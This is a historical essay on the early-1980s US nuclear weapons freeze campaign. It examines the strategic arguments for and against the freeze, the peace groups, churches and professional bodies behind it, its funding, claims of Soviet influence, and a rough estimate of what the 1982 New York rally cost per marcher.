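Reagan's main objection was that a freeze would "only codify existing Soviet advantages." Richard Burt, the State Department's director of politico-military affairs, made the detailed case in an April 1982 *U.S. News* piece, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted. Burt counted 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles, with 1,200 warheads, that could hit America's European allies, and said the United States had no equivalent. He added that newer Soviet long-range missiles threatened a large fraction of the American missiles in silos.

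Hatfield replied that the United States still had more warheads overall and that they were far more accurate. He also disputed that Europe was defenseless, since American submarines were stationed within range of the Soviet Union and two of them could destroy every major Russian city.

The physicists Feiveson and von Hippel examined the numbers of "counterforce" weapons, those designed to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons, in more detail in *The freeze and the counterforce race* (*Physics Today*, January 1983). Burt had a point on this measure. The Soviet Union had about four accurate warheads on its newest large missiles for every American silo, while the United States had only about one and a half Minuteman warheads per Soviet silo. But only a quarter of American strategic warheads were on land-based missiles, compared with two-thirds of Soviet ones. Even a perfect strike on the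 silos would have left the United States with its missile submarines at sea.

The freeze would also have stopped the Reagan administration from adding more than 10,000 warheads, each of which it expected could destroy a Soviet silo. Critics of the freeze wanted these weapons to close the gap, but the physicists Feiveson and von Hippel thought adding them would be dangerous. Soviet leaders, fearing for their missiles, might adopt a policy of launching them as soon as they had warning of an attack, and the warning time could be under ten minutes. By this argument, freezing an uneven balance was safer than reaching an even one in which both sides could destroy each other's missiles.

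Critics were right that the Soviets led in land-based missiles, but the arsenals as a whole were roughly balanced, as supporters said. Non-specialists had much the same argument. In the Montana Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Human Services Committee* (1983), Representative Vincent, who sponsored a freeze resolution, conceded that the Soviets were slightly ahead in land-based missiles but denied that either side was superior overall. His opponent, Representative Phillips, complained that the resolution ignored whether the balance was fair. Another member asked Phillips whether the country already had enough weapons to destroy the other side and, if so, what difference the count made. Phillips replied, "We probably do," and went back to discussing the count.

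### Could anyone verify it, and would it block reductions?

Burt thought a freeze would be extremely difficult to verify because it would require extensive inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet Union had traditionally refused. Hatfield answered, as Forsberg did, that a complete halt would be easier to check than a limit, because any test or new production would be a violation and intelligence agencies would no longer have to look for subtle deviations from what a treaty allowed.

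This reply works well for missile tests, which satellites and other sensors could detect. It is weaker for warhead production, which can go on inside a building that looks the same from above whether or not it is in use. Forsberg's own plan included on-site inspection, so it depended on a concession Soviet leaders had not yet made.

Supporters had a better argument about timing. The lobbying group Common Cause quoted the former presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner to the Montana committee: "The weapons of today are easier to count and monitor than those of tomorrow." Feiveson and von Hippel explained that a side whose fixed missiles became vulnerable might put new ones on mobile launchers, which would be much harder to count by satellite.

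Burt also defended Reagan's claim that a freeze would remove the Soviet incentive to negotiate cuts. His evidence was that the Soviets had agreed to talk about missiles in Europe only after NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new ones of its own. Hatfield answered that you can't put a freight train into reverse until you have stopped it. Don Clark, a retired Air Force colonel who had served on American arms control delegations, argued in Montana that negotiators would find it easier to agree on cuts to the weapons already in service than on cuts that also covered everything both sides were about to add.

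Forsberg complained that Reagan attacked the freeze for being both too ambitious and not ambitious enough. She also thought he misdescribed it by talking as if the campaign wanted to preserve the current number of weapons, when it wanted to stop new types and then reduce the number. He had some excuse for this, since the campaign had left reductions to later negotiations.

### "Strategic vacuity"

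The columnist Charles Krauthammer accused the freeze of "strategic vacuity." This was unfair to some of its supporters, since Feiveson and von Hippel's case was entirely about strategy. But they argued for stopping counterforce weapons, while the Call would have stopped nearly everything, including new weapons that might have been less vulnerable to attack and so less tempting to fire early. When *U.S. News* asked Hatfield about vulnerable land-based missiles, he suggested that negotiators could discuss moving some of them onto small coastal submarines, which would probably have required an exception to a strict halt.

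Krauthammer's charge therefore has some force against the freeze as a plan for managing nuclear weapons, but much less against it as a way to get millions of people to agree. Heritage itself called the proposals' simplicity one of the campaign's key selling points. It believed many voters had used the ballot to express a general hope without thinking about the details.

### Did it ask too little?

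People on the left also criticized the freeze for being easy to support. Howard Lisnoff, who had campaigned for it in Rhode Island, later wrote in CounterPunch that the movement "made no demands on power." He remembered a worker from Electric Boat, which built nuclear submarines, happily signing his petition. Lisnoff's explanation was that signing required no effort and meant nothing. (The freeze would also have allowed replacement submarines, so the man was not necessarily signing away his job.)

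In Waging Nonviolence, an activist who had gone to jail for protests at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory recalls a more principled objection to the freeze. He and his friends thought the United States, having invented nuclear weapons, should dismantle its own whatever the Soviets did. They were wary of the freeze campaign because it avoided civil disobedience and sometimes seemed to care more about stopping the arms race than about abolishing the bomb.

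The freeze did have some effect on those in power. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited it with prompting Congress to refuse in December 1982 to fund immediate production of the MX, a new land-based missile. They wrote that no modern president had lost a vote on a major weapons program before. But Congress had only delayed the money. Forsberg recalled with dismay that in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by a wide margin, then voted for the MX three weeks later. A nonbinding call for negotiations was evidently as easy for members of Congress to support as the petition had been for the man from Electric Boat.

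The campaign seems to have lost few activists by making a moderate demand. A former intern at the pacifist War Resisters League wrote in a comment on the *Waging Nonviolence* essay that some people in the League's office in 1984 thought the freeze was not radical enough. Others replied that it had led millions of people to question American military policy. He recalled that many of the pacifists who complained about the freeze cooperated with it anyway, and that pacifists held many of its leadership positions.

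## The peace groups, churches and professional bodies that carried the campaign

### What was in place in 1980

Many of the pacifists who led the freeze had worked together long before it. AFSC, Clergy and Laity Concerned and the Fellowship of Reconciliation published the Call with Forsberg's institute. The three groups were also the main backers of Mobilization for Survival, the coalition Forsberg spoke to in December 1979. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) ranks Mobilization among the largest anti-nuclear coalitions of the era, so her ten-minute speech reached much of the organized peace movement.

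These groups already wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* records that Mobilization had also proposed a three-year moratorium on nuclear power. Kemper's *More Than a FREEZE* argues that the political resources for a mass campaign existed by 1979, but activists lacked a way to unite them.

Unlike most new campaigns, AFSC already had staff working in the right places. After the Massachusetts vote, its Vermont coordinator, David McCauley, brought a hand-drawn chart to a meeting of the New England peace committee and promised that 15 Vermont towns would vote for the freeze in 1981 and 175 in 1982. His plan included a walk from Washington to Moscow, both small crossroads in Vermont. By AFSC's count, 17 towns voted yes in 1981 and 177 in 1982, and its state coordinators led most of the organizing elsewhere in New England too. AFSC's figures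 are higher than the usual ones, and the forecast may have been adjusted in its history to fit the results. But even if only about 160 towns approved the freeze in 1982, McCauley's forecast from a year earlier was off by less than a tenth.

The other two groups had ties to churches and had long worked for unpopular causes. The civil rights organizer Anne Braden recalls in Southern Exposure (1982) that members of the Fellowship of Reconciliation went to jail for opposing the draft in the Second World War and then joined the first "freedom rides" against segregated buses. Clergy and Laity Concerned grew out of religious opposition to the Vietnam War. The Foreign Policy Association says Terry Provance, AFSC's disarmament coordinator, arguably did more than anyone else to turn parts of the old antiwar coalition into the freeze movement.

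SANE had once been much larger than it was in 1980. It had about 25,000 members within a year of its founding in 1957, and 20,000 people attended its rally at Madison Square Garden in 1960. According to EBSCO's history of the group, the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere eased public worry about fallout and sped up SANE's loss of members. The group then split over Vietnam. *Nuclear Protest Movements*, an encyclopedia entry, says it had "fallen into decay" before the revival of the early 1980s. But SANE still had useful contacts, and in August 1981, days after Reagan announced that the US would produce neutron bombs, more than 24 environmental, peace and religious groups signed a letter of protest it circulated.

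Women's peace groups also had a long history. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom was founded in 1915, and *Southern Exposure* ran an article on it in its 1982 issue on peace organizing. Many of the freeze's leaders were women, including Forsberg, Frances Crowe, Helen Caldicott and Cora Weiss, who was active in the disarmament program of Manhattan's Riverside Church. Other women preferred more confrontational protest and set up a women's peace camp in upstate New York, modeled on the one at Greenham Common in England. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* counts the camp as part of the wider movement, though it opened in 1983, a year after the New York rally.

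The movement against nuclear power was younger, and probably the most practiced at local organizing. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire. This movement had trained Kehler. According to the International Disarmament Institute, the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and a leak at the Indian Point plant, north of New York City, in 1980 brought more of the movement's members together with peace groups.

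### Doctors, lawyers and professors

Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) was little more than a name in 1980. *Physicians for Social Responsibility*, a short history of the group, traces it to a set of 1962 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on the medical effects of nuclear war. The group went dormant during the Vietnam War and began to revive in 1978. In March 1982, *Time* reported on the progress that PSR and several newer groups had made.

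| Group | Starting point | March 1982 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians for Social Responsibility | 10 doctors when Caldicott took over in 1979 | 11,000 members, 85 chapters in 45 states, 22 staff |
| Lawyers Alliance for Nuclear Arms Control | 200 members when its Boston office opened, about a year earlier | 700 members |
| Ground Zero | Founded in late 1980 | 10 paid staff, 400 volunteers in 140 cities |
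| Chicago Area Faculty for a Freeze | Formed in January 1982 | About 350 professors from 42 colleges and universities |

PSR's members lectured on what a 20-megaton bomb would do to people, from impact to radiation sickness. Its director, Thomas Halsted, said that when a speaker got to the effects of the bomb, "the coffee cups stop rattling." He thought people trusted the group because it was scientific and spoke about only one issue.

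Physicians for Social Responsibility backed the freeze, but Ground Zero and the Lawyers Alliance chose not to endorse any particular proposal. Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear strategy at the National Security Council, founded Ground Zero to teach people about the dangers of nuclear war. In April 1982 it held a week of talks, films and vigils in 650 communities. Anyone who came away worried could easily find a freeze petition, so Ground Zero probably helped the campaign even though it didn't endorse the freeze.

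The Union of Concerned Scientists fully endorsed the freeze, and Kemper credits it and the Federation of American Scientists with providing "knowledge and infrastructure" for the peace movement. Well-known scientists such as Hans Bethe and Carl Sagan attacked Reagan's nuclear policies in the media. When officials said ordinary people did not understand nuclear strategy, the campaign could point to scientists who had helped build the bomb.

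Many more organizations joined because their own members asked them to. Wittner explains that activists took freeze resolutions to groups they already belonged to, and that hundreds of national organizations eventually endorsed the freeze. These included the American Nurses Association, the National Education Association and the Young Women's Christian Association. Many of the endorsers had never taken a position on national defense before. A nurse who heard about the freeze from her own association had some reason to trust the source.

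A long list of endorsements is weaker evidence of organizing strength than it appears. A convention can pass a resolution in a few minutes without giving any money or staff time. Some of the most impressive endorsements also came late. Twenty-five national unions backed the freeze, as did the AFL-CIO, which had generally been hawkish during the Cold War. But the AFL-CIO's support was reported in October 1983, well after the campaign had become popular, when endorsing it was much safer than it would have been in 1980.

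### A small office in St. Louis

The National Clearinghouse in St. Louis was the campaign's central office, but it did not direct a membership. Cortright (2024), who worked for SANE during the campaign, describes the campaign's mission in *Peace Movements and Policy* as supporting state and local freeze groups. The founders thought the power to stop the arms race had to come from the bottom up, so the office existed to help people organizing in their own towns.

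The organizers chose St. Louis partly for appearances, but part of Kehler's background worked against the image they wanted. He had degrees from Harvard and Stanford but had also been sentenced to 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft. Wittner describes him as clean-cut, articulate and good at building consensus, and just as keen as Forsberg to keep the campaign in the mainstream.

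By 1983 the campaign also had a representative in Washington. A letter in the Reagan Library, written to members of Congress during the House debate on the freeze, lists an address for him on Capitol Hill and one for the clearinghouse in St. Louis.

Local groups kept their own names and often their own priorities. The TriCollege Libraries' *Freeze Campaigns (State and Local) Collected Records* lists an Ames Bilateral Freeze Campaign in Iowa, a Waltham Concerned Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Weapons Freeze in Massachusetts, and many others. In Atlanta, organizers ran a joint campaign for the freeze and "Jobs with Peace," which suited a city where military spending competed with social programs. In California, the businessman Harold Willens pushed to keep other issues out of the ballot measure, which annoyed some grassroots organizers.

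This loose structure made joining easy. An existing peace committee could become a freeze group at its next meeting, without applying to anyone or changing its bylaws. That probably explains why new groups appeared faster than Kehler's staff could list them. The loose structure also meant the national office could not direct the groups or even count them reliably, so nobody knew exactly how many active members the campaign had.

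### The Catholic bishops and other churches

Churches could reach people who would never have gone to a peace group meeting. By March 1982 the National Council of Churches, whose member denominations had about 40 million Protestants, supported a two-sided freeze. The American Baptist Churches, with 1.6 million members, had declared the previous December that the presence of nuclear weapons was an affront to Christian belief. Wittner writes that all the major religious bodies except the fundamentalist denominations eventually backed the freeze.

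Support also came from outside the liberal churches. In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon church came out against the nuclear arms race and the plan to base MX missiles in Utah and Nevada. They had a local reason, since the system would have covered 25,000 square miles of the region. Sojourners, the Christian community whose members had helped persuade Hatfield, had an evangelical background. It described itself in an advertisement in Nuclear Times (1987) as having helped organize the freeze campaign.

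The Catholic bishops went furthest in developing their own position. In November 1980 they decided to review the church's teaching on war and peace, and appointed a committee of five, including its chairman, Archbishop Joseph Bernardin. Two other members were Thomas Gumbleton, a leading member of the Catholic peace organization Pax Christi, and John O'Connor, who helped lead the church's ministry to the armed forces. The remaining two had taken no public position. The committee interviewed Reagan's secretaries of defense and state, as well as former officials, and heard their case for nuclear deterrence.

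Individual bishops spoke out before the committee did. Twelve Texas bishops condemned the neutron bomb in the summer of 1981. Bishop Leroy Matthiesen of Amarillo, Texas, urged Catholics at a nearby nuclear weapons plant to consider changing jobs and set up a $10,000 fund for those who quit. By March 1982, at least 70 of the country's 368 Catholic bishops, about a fifth, had spoken against the arms race or for a freeze. Catholics whose own bishop had done so could no longer easily dismiss the freeze as a cause for radicals.

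The committee produced three drafts, and newspapers covered each closely. Catholic members of the Reagan administration wrote to the bishops to try to change the text. The bishops approved the final pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, by 238 votes to 9 at a special meeting in Chicago in May 1983. It accepted nuclear deterrence only as an interim position while governments took effective steps toward disarmament, and it called for an immediate freeze followed by a complete ban on nuclear tests.

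The bishops approved this letter almost a year after the New York rally, so it did not bring about the campaign's rise, though the arguments over the drafts may have helped to sustain it. They had begun their review in the same month as the Massachusetts vote, when hardly any newspaper had mentioned the freeze. The campaign therefore did not simply recruit them. They were already worried about the collapse of arms control and the growing talk of fighting a nuclear war, and the freeze gave them a specific proposal to support. The same was probably true of other churches, which makes it hard to say how much of their help resulted from the campaign's organizing.

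### Building the June 12 coalition

One organizer of the June 12 rally recalled in The Nation, on the rally's fortieth anniversary, that they had worked on it for 18 months. If so, they started around December 1980, three months before the freeze campaign's first national conference. The June 12 Rally Committee was a national coalition that included SANE and Mobilization for Survival. Bradford Martin's chapter on the freeze, published by Macmillan, lists among the sponsors the American Friends Service Committee, the Fellowship of Reconciliation, Pax Christi, Physicians for Social Responsibility, the National Lawyers Guild and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the civil rights organization that Martin Luther King Jr. had led. Martin calls the organizers "the usual suspects" and thinks the breadth of the crowd made the rally different.

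The coalition's members argued over whether the rally should also oppose US military intervention abroad, how to bring more people of color into the leadership, and how much control the leadership should have. The organizer who wrote in *The Nation* thought the coalition had not always made the best decisions. In April 1982, two months before the rally, a newspaper covered these disputes under the headline "War in Peace," which is now in the collection of the UCLA Asian American Studies Center.

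The National Black United Front, the Asian American Caucus for Disarmament, Hispanics for Survival and Disarmament and an umbrella group of Black organizations all took part in the campaign. HuffPost's *June 12, 1982 and Obama's Trip to Hiroshima* reports that minority groups formed their own Third World and Progressive People's Coalition, which called for unilateral nuclear disarmament. Forsberg had designed the freeze to avoid that kind of demand.

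The rally's theme was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs." It kept the demand that both sides freeze, added the social spending that many of the coalition's members cared about more, and left out military intervention. Supporters of the freeze, pacifists who wanted to go further, and groups worried about cuts to social programs could all march behind it.

The coalition also included Communists. Michael Myerson headed the US Peace Council, a job he had taken at the Communist Party's request. In *Forty Years Ago, a Million People Descended on New York’s Central Park*, Myerson (2022) describes himself as one of the rally's organizers and as a party member whom the leadership distrusted. Reagan later claimed that the Communist-dominated World Peace Council had originated the freeze. Myerson's role is some evidence that Communists helped with the rally, but it doesn't support Reagan's claim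 about the freeze's origin. In March 1983, a declassified FBI report confirmed that there was no evidence the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement.

Local groups did most of the work of getting people to New York. In the months before the rally, about 600 of them organized buses, trains and car caravans, sold bus tickets, gave talks and contacted local newspapers. About 5,000 people volunteered to help run the rally. The Daily Tar Heel (1982) reported that in North Carolina, the Coalition for Disarmament promoted the New York trip and held its own march through Carrboro and Chapel Hill the weekend before. The march let people who could not get to New York take part, and gave those who were going a chance to meet their fellow passengers.

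The organizers stayed on good terms with the city almost to the end. On June 11, The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuke marchers threaten to block UN missions* (1982) described a threatened blockade as the first potential break in that cooperation. The War Resisters League and other groups planned sit-ins at the UN missions of the five nuclear powers for Monday, June 14. Scheduling the sit-ins two days after the rally let families and first-time protesters attend the rally without risking arrest.

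Six hundred groups would have had to bring an average of 1,250 people each to make up a crowd of 750,000. A national organization with many chapters could have brought that many and may count as one group. But a local peace committee filling two or three buses would have brought fewer than 200, so a large part of the crowd probably came independently, much of it from in and around New York.

### Did the organizations make the campaign fast?

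Existing organizations clearly saved the campaign time. Forsberg did not have to find 600 activists one by one, and McCauley did not have to raise money for a salary before planning for the Vermont town meetings. But most of these groups had existed throughout the 1970s without drawing a crowd against nuclear weapons close to the size of the one in 1982.

Activists had already tried to start a mass movement, but several protests they held between 1976 and 1979 did not produce one. In 1976 the War Resisters League organized the Continental Walk, which sent several columns of marchers toward Washington to protest a new military buildup. Activists rallied at the UN in May 1978. In October 1979, on the fiftieth anniversary of the stock market crash, a group calling itself the Manhattan Project protested on Wall Street against corporations that funded the arms race.

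The largest anti-nuclear rally of the 1970s opposed nuclear power. Roughly 200,000 people attended it in lower Manhattan in September 1979, six months after Three Mile Island, and several famous musicians took part. So activists could already draw a very large crowd in New York soon after an alarming event. The June 12 organizers hoped for a little over 200,000 people, presumably because they thought their organizations could bring out that many in a good year. About half a million more came, and it is much harder to credit their turnout to organizations that had existed since the 1970s.

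Some of the difference may have come from organizations that had grown. PSR had no chapters in the South in 1981 and 16 by March 1982. Caldicott's speeches and the work of PSR's staff must have helped, but she had been giving the same warning since at least 1979, so PSR's thousandfold growth in under three years probably also reflected a public that had become much more willing to listen. New members then recruit others, so PSR's growth was partly a result of rising demand and partly a cause of it.

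When the UN held its third special session on disarmament in 1988, peace groups again rallied in Central Park. Police said 11,000 marchers set out from the UN and the crowd grew to more than 60,000 in the park, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). That was less than a tenth of the 1982 crowd, but the movement was in some ways better organized by then. SANE and the freeze campaign had merged in 1987, and Cortright dates the peak of membership growth at SANE and similar groups to 1986.

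The comparison is imperfect, because the 1988 organizers may have put less work into their rally. The United States and the Soviet Union had also just agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, so people had less reason to march. But that second difference is itself evidence that demand mattered. SANE had also lost members after the 1963 test ban, when the danger seemed to recede.

There is better evidence that organization determined who took part. In 1982, SCLC led a pilgrimage that stopped in 64 Southern communities and called for an end to the arms race. Braden complained that newspapers mostly presented it as a march for voting rights, and she called the peace movement's whiteness its "Achilles heel." She thought Black Southerners were at least as opposed to the arms race as white ones, but that white peace groups had few ties to the organizations that could reach them. If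 she was right, the campaign failed to reach many willing supporters even at its height.

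## How much money the campaign had and when it came

Building ties to Black organizations in the South would have taken paid organizers, and the national campaign had hardly any. Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, compares the freeze with two earlier American peace campaigns. He mentions only two full-time traveling organizers on the freeze staff and two field coordinators in St. Louis. The staff wanted a bigger field program, but money was short and the campaign also wanted more lobbyists in Washington.

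### The national office's budget

There was no national campaign to fund in 1979 or most of 1980. Forsberg was setting up her institute, and the peace groups that published the Call with the institute paid their own staff. Kehler told WGBH that the ballot drive in western Massachusetts used television spots, so it had at least a little money of its own.

Kehler recalled several years later that the campaign's national budget was about $40,000 in its first year. He did not say when that year began, but it probably ran from the Georgetown conference in March 1981, after which he became the first person on the payroll, to about March 1982. If so, the number of New England town meetings voting for the freeze each year rose from 16 to about 190 while the national office was spending less than $800 a week.

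According to Kleidman, the budget later rose to $1.3 million a year in 1984 dollars, and the national paid staff grew to 25. State and local groups hired the equivalent of another 55 full-time employees. Kleidman does not say which year the budget was for, but it was presumably 1983 or 1984, because he writes that the large donations arrived after the campaign took off and fell dramatically after 1984. Adjusted for inflation, the national office was then spending about 30 times what it had spent in its first year.

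This fits Kehler's recollection that the campaign was raising more money than ever as the 1984 election approached, although reporters had been calling it dead since the New York rally. An annual series could probably replace these two figures, because the State Historical Society of Missouri's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign Records, 1980-1988* include the campaign's financial reports among their 816 folders.

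### Who gave

The early money came mostly from a few wealthy people, particularly around Boston and New York, who liked the idea of a citizens' campaign. Kehler could not remember any foundation support in the first year or so. Kleidman adds that peace groups contributed some funds and other help, enough to hire a small staff and publicize the proposal.

After the Vermont votes in March 1982, donors started calling the office to ask where to send a check. When Kehler offered to write a proposal, they told him not to bother. He had never seen anything like it in his years as an organizer and did not expect to see it again.

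Small donations came largely through the local groups, some of which employed door-to-door canvassers. In an early 1983 task list, now in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (1 of 16)*, the campaign told local organizers to "get proxies and money now" and to collect money at letter-writing parties. Little of this money seems to have reached St. Louis. The campaign had at first charged its local groups no dues. Some sent contributions, but others could not or would not.

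Churches also gave money, but their most useful contribution was probably staff. The AFSC, a Quaker organization, was already paying the people who organized the New England town meetings, so their work cost the campaign nothing.

Kleidman says that after the takeoff, major funding came from foundations and individuals who were not usually part of the peace movement. Neither he nor Kehler says what share each kind of donor provided. Some critics, including Cockburn and Ridgeway, argued that donors close to the Democratic Party, and businesses that Reagan's policies had hurt, steered the campaign toward more moderate demands and away from local activism. Kleidman partly agrees, but points out that the money also let the national office do more for local groups.

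The campaign also benefited from having few local opponents to outspend. Kehler said that journalists covering the early ballot drives complained that they could not find anyone local to argue against the freeze. He contrasted this with a later referendum on a nuclear power plant in the same part of Massachusetts, where the utilities outspent their opponents ten to one. The freeze's main opponents were in Washington and had no organization in the small towns voting on it.

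### Foundation grants

Philanthropy Roundtable, a conservative association of charitable donors, gives the foundations a much larger role. It says the Ford Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Rockefeller Family Fund spent about $7 million between 1974 and 1982 "to build up anti-nuclear groups." If so, this would be the best evidence that the money came before the campaign, since most of those years were before the freeze campaign began.

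But $7 million over nine years is less than $800,000 a year from three foundations together. Philanthropy Roundtable does not list the recipients, and "anti-nuclear groups" in the 1970s could easily include opponents of nuclear power. Ford had also been paying for arms control research at Harvard, MIT and Cornell since 1973, and the total may include those grants. Some of the money may well have helped organizations that later joined the freeze, but it is unlikely to explain why they drew a much bigger crowd in 1982 than in 1978.

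A board member of the American Civil Liberties Union in San Francisco started the Ploughshares Fund in 1981 as a new kind of donor that would coordinate gifts to disarmament groups and help shape their strategies. Philanthropy Roundtable credits it with channeling more than $100 million to peace groups over more than three decades, but the fund was at most 18 months old at the time of the New York rally.

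Total foundation giving rose steeply after the rally. The Christian Science Monitor's *Grants grow, but most schools pay for peace studies themselves*, from January 1986, reports that at least 74 foundations were funding work on preventing war. Their grants grew by more than 200 percent between 1982 and 1984, to $52 million. This implies that they gave no more than about $17 million in 1982, much of which may have come after June.

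In a 1985 survey, the Forum Institute in Washington found that almost three-quarters of the foundation money went to think tanks and similar research bodies. If that share applied in 1984, between $13 million and $14 million was left for everything else, including organizing, public information and exchanges with Soviet citizens. The freeze campaign's national budget at its peak was about a tenth of that remainder.

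Many foundation officials did not want to fund a protest movement. "We don't consider ourselves part of the peace movement," said Arthur Singer of the Sloan Foundation, which preferred to help the country "better understand the nuclear age." Sloan had committed half a million dollars a year for six years to training 420 college instructors, a total of more than twice the freeze campaign's largest annual budget.

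The MacArthur Foundation, which began its program in 1984, also started with scholars. Benedict, Platz and Schlater's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* traces its interest to Jerome Wiesner, a board member and former presidential science adviser. Wiesner thought young researchers would ask established experts "rude questions." MacArthur therefore paid for fellowships at major universities, for scholars elsewhere, and for research and writing by individuals, including some journalists and activists. One of its 1984 grants was closer to public education. It gave the Committee for National Security $150,000 over three years to study public understanding of security issues and to find new connections among the groups interested in them (MacArthur Foundation, *Committee for National Security*).

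Smaller foundations were more useful to organizers. The Peace Development Fund, based in western Massachusetts, quadrupled its grants between 1982 and 1984, usually giving a recipient less than $5,000. A grant that size would have meant a lot to a volunteer committee, since the whole national campaign had started with about $40,000. But this growth also came mainly after the New York rally. Joan Kroc, heiress to the McDonald's fortune, spent millions on newspaper and magazine advertisements for disarmament and other advocacy in 1985, three years after the rally.

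### Did Moscow direct the campaign or pay for it?

Reagan offered another explanation for the campaign's growth. In an October 1982 speech in Columbus, Ohio, he said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating sincere supporters of the freeze. When a reporter asked at a November press conference whether he had any evidence of foreign involvement, he said there was "plenty," according to the transcript in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. He said that foreign agents had helped organize big demonstrations, such as the one in New York, and "create and keep such a movement going."

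Forsberg believed that his main source was Barron's *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, an October 1982 article in *Reader's Digest*. The magazine's editors accepted that most people in the movement were patriotic and sensible, but claimed that promoters of communist tyranny had penetrated and distorted it. Forsberg found only three specific allegations against the freeze campaign in the article, and answered each of them:

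- The campaign held its founding conference a month after Brezhnev mentioned a freeze in a 1981 speech. Forsberg replied that she had published the Call in April 1980 and that activists began planning the conference that September.
- Two Soviet guests attended the conference. The organizers had invited them to say publicly how their government might respond to a freeze. The guests were unenthusiastic and urged the Americans to ratify SALT II instead.
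- Terry Provance of AFSC went to the first meeting of the US Peace Council, a pro-Soviet group. Forsberg said he stayed for two hours, to make sure that AFSC was not involved.

None of the three was about money. The second is slight evidence against the charge, because if a government had been secretly running the campaign, its agents would presumably have praised the campaign's central demand.

In December 1982, the House Intelligence Committee released FBI and CIA testimony from its hearings on Soviet influence. Its chairman, Edward Boland, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the hearings had produced no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the freeze movement. Boland was not entirely disinterested, since part of his own district had voted on the 1980 ballot question. But Edward O'Malley, who ran the FBI's intelligence division, agreed with him on the main point. He told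 the committee that he would not attribute the large turnout in New York to Communist groups. Time's *The KGB* reports that he thought the KGB had not "significantly" manipulated the American movement.

O'Malley also gave evidence that Reagan's defenders could use. In testimony that White House staff copied into a file now in the Reagan Library, he described the World Peace Council as the largest Soviet front organization and said it had given the peace movement its highest priority. He told the committee that KGB officers had recently asked their contacts in the American movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets.

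In a December 20 editorial, preserved in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* (1983), the *Wall Street Journal* argued from this testimony that Communist involvement mattered even if it had not produced the crowd. The newspaper accepted that most of the movement was sincere, but complained that marchers in New York carried no signs about the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. It suspected that Communists in the coalition had helped turn attention away from Soviet weapons. Perhaps they had tried to, but demonstrators usually complain about their own government, and the freeze would have stopped Soviet weapons as well as American ones.

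In a January 4, 1983, memo in the same folder, Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff wrote that the committee's report supported the president's "careful and limited statement that there is influence." That was a much weaker claim than Reagan's the previous November, when he said foreign agents had helped create the movement.

The FBI's 29-page report of March 1983 concluded that the Soviets did not directly control or manipulate the movement. C. W. Young, a Republican on the committee, released it to warn people about Soviet tactics, so it is unlikely anyone had toned it down to protect the freeze. According to an Associated Press story held by the Bentley Historical Library, the bureau did find that the KGB was seeking contacts among religious figures and collecting biographical information on activists it might recruit. It also found that the US Peace Council had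 played an important part in planning the June 12 rally.

The Associated Press account does not mention any Soviet payment to the freeze campaign. The closest claim in the *Journal* editorial came from Bruno Kreisky, the chancellor of neutral Austria, who said that the Soviets had spent millions on the peace campaign, but the editorial cited him in a passage about European movements. A national budget of $40,000 left little room for a secret subsidy, and the US Peace Council was only one member of a large rally coalition. The evidence therefore supports the view that the Soviets tried to influence the movement and that pro-Soviet Americans gave some real help with the rally, but not that Soviet direction or money explains the campaign's size.

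The charge still gave opponents something to say. Kehler recalled that city councillors and state legislators repeated it when activists brought them freeze resolutions.

Other opponents pointed to domestic funding. In March 1983 Phyllis Schlafly, president of the conservative Eagle Forum, wrote to senators about a lobbying coalition of 18 organizations that supported the freeze. She said that half of them were tax-exempt charities or had a charitable arm, and that at least four had received substantial federal funding. She thought this showed a professional operation posing as a grassroots movement. But she did not name the four, and a federal grant for an association's ordinary work would not have been money for the freeze. The coalition's funding in 1983 is also weak evidence about how the movement had grown by June 1982. Leonard Holihan, who supplied the leaked documents behind her letter,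 had a London office and had earlier organized against the British peace movement, so the campaign against the freeze had some foreign help too.

### What each marcher cost

Kehler's $40,000 is the only firm figure for national spending before the New York rally. That is about 5 cents for each of the 750,000 marchers. Prices have risen roughly 3.4-fold since 1982, so in 2026 dollars the campaign spent about $136,000, or 18 cents a marcher.

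The figure is too low to use as a budget for a march because it leaves out almost all the spending that brought people to New York, including whatever the national office spent after its first year. The table adds rough estimates for some of the other costs. These rest on assumptions chosen to show the likely scale, and any estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

| Cost | Assumption | Total (1982 dollars) | Per marcher (1982 dollars) | Per marcher (2026 dollars) |
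| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National office, first year | Kehler's figure | $40,000 | $0.05 | $0.18 |
| National office, first half of 1982 | Spending already at its later peak rate | $600,000 | $0.80 | $2.70 |
| Volunteer time | 20,000 people giving two hours a week for 13 weeks, at the $3.35 minimum wage | $1.7 million | $2.30 | $7.90 |
| Staff of two allied groups | 32 employees of PSR and Ground Zero for half a year, at $15,000 a year | $240,000 | $0.30 | $1.10 |
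| Travel | 250,000 marchers paying $20 each | $5 million | $6.70 | $22.70 |
| Total | | $7.6 million | About $10 | About $35 |

Even this leaves out the salaries of AFSC and church staff, the money that about 600 local groups spent on publicity, and the value of the news coverage after the Vermont votes, which no peace group could have afforded to buy as advertising. It also leaves out the rally's budget, for which a reliable figure is hard to find. About 5,000 volunteers helped to run the rally, but the organizers still needed a stage, a sound system and an office.

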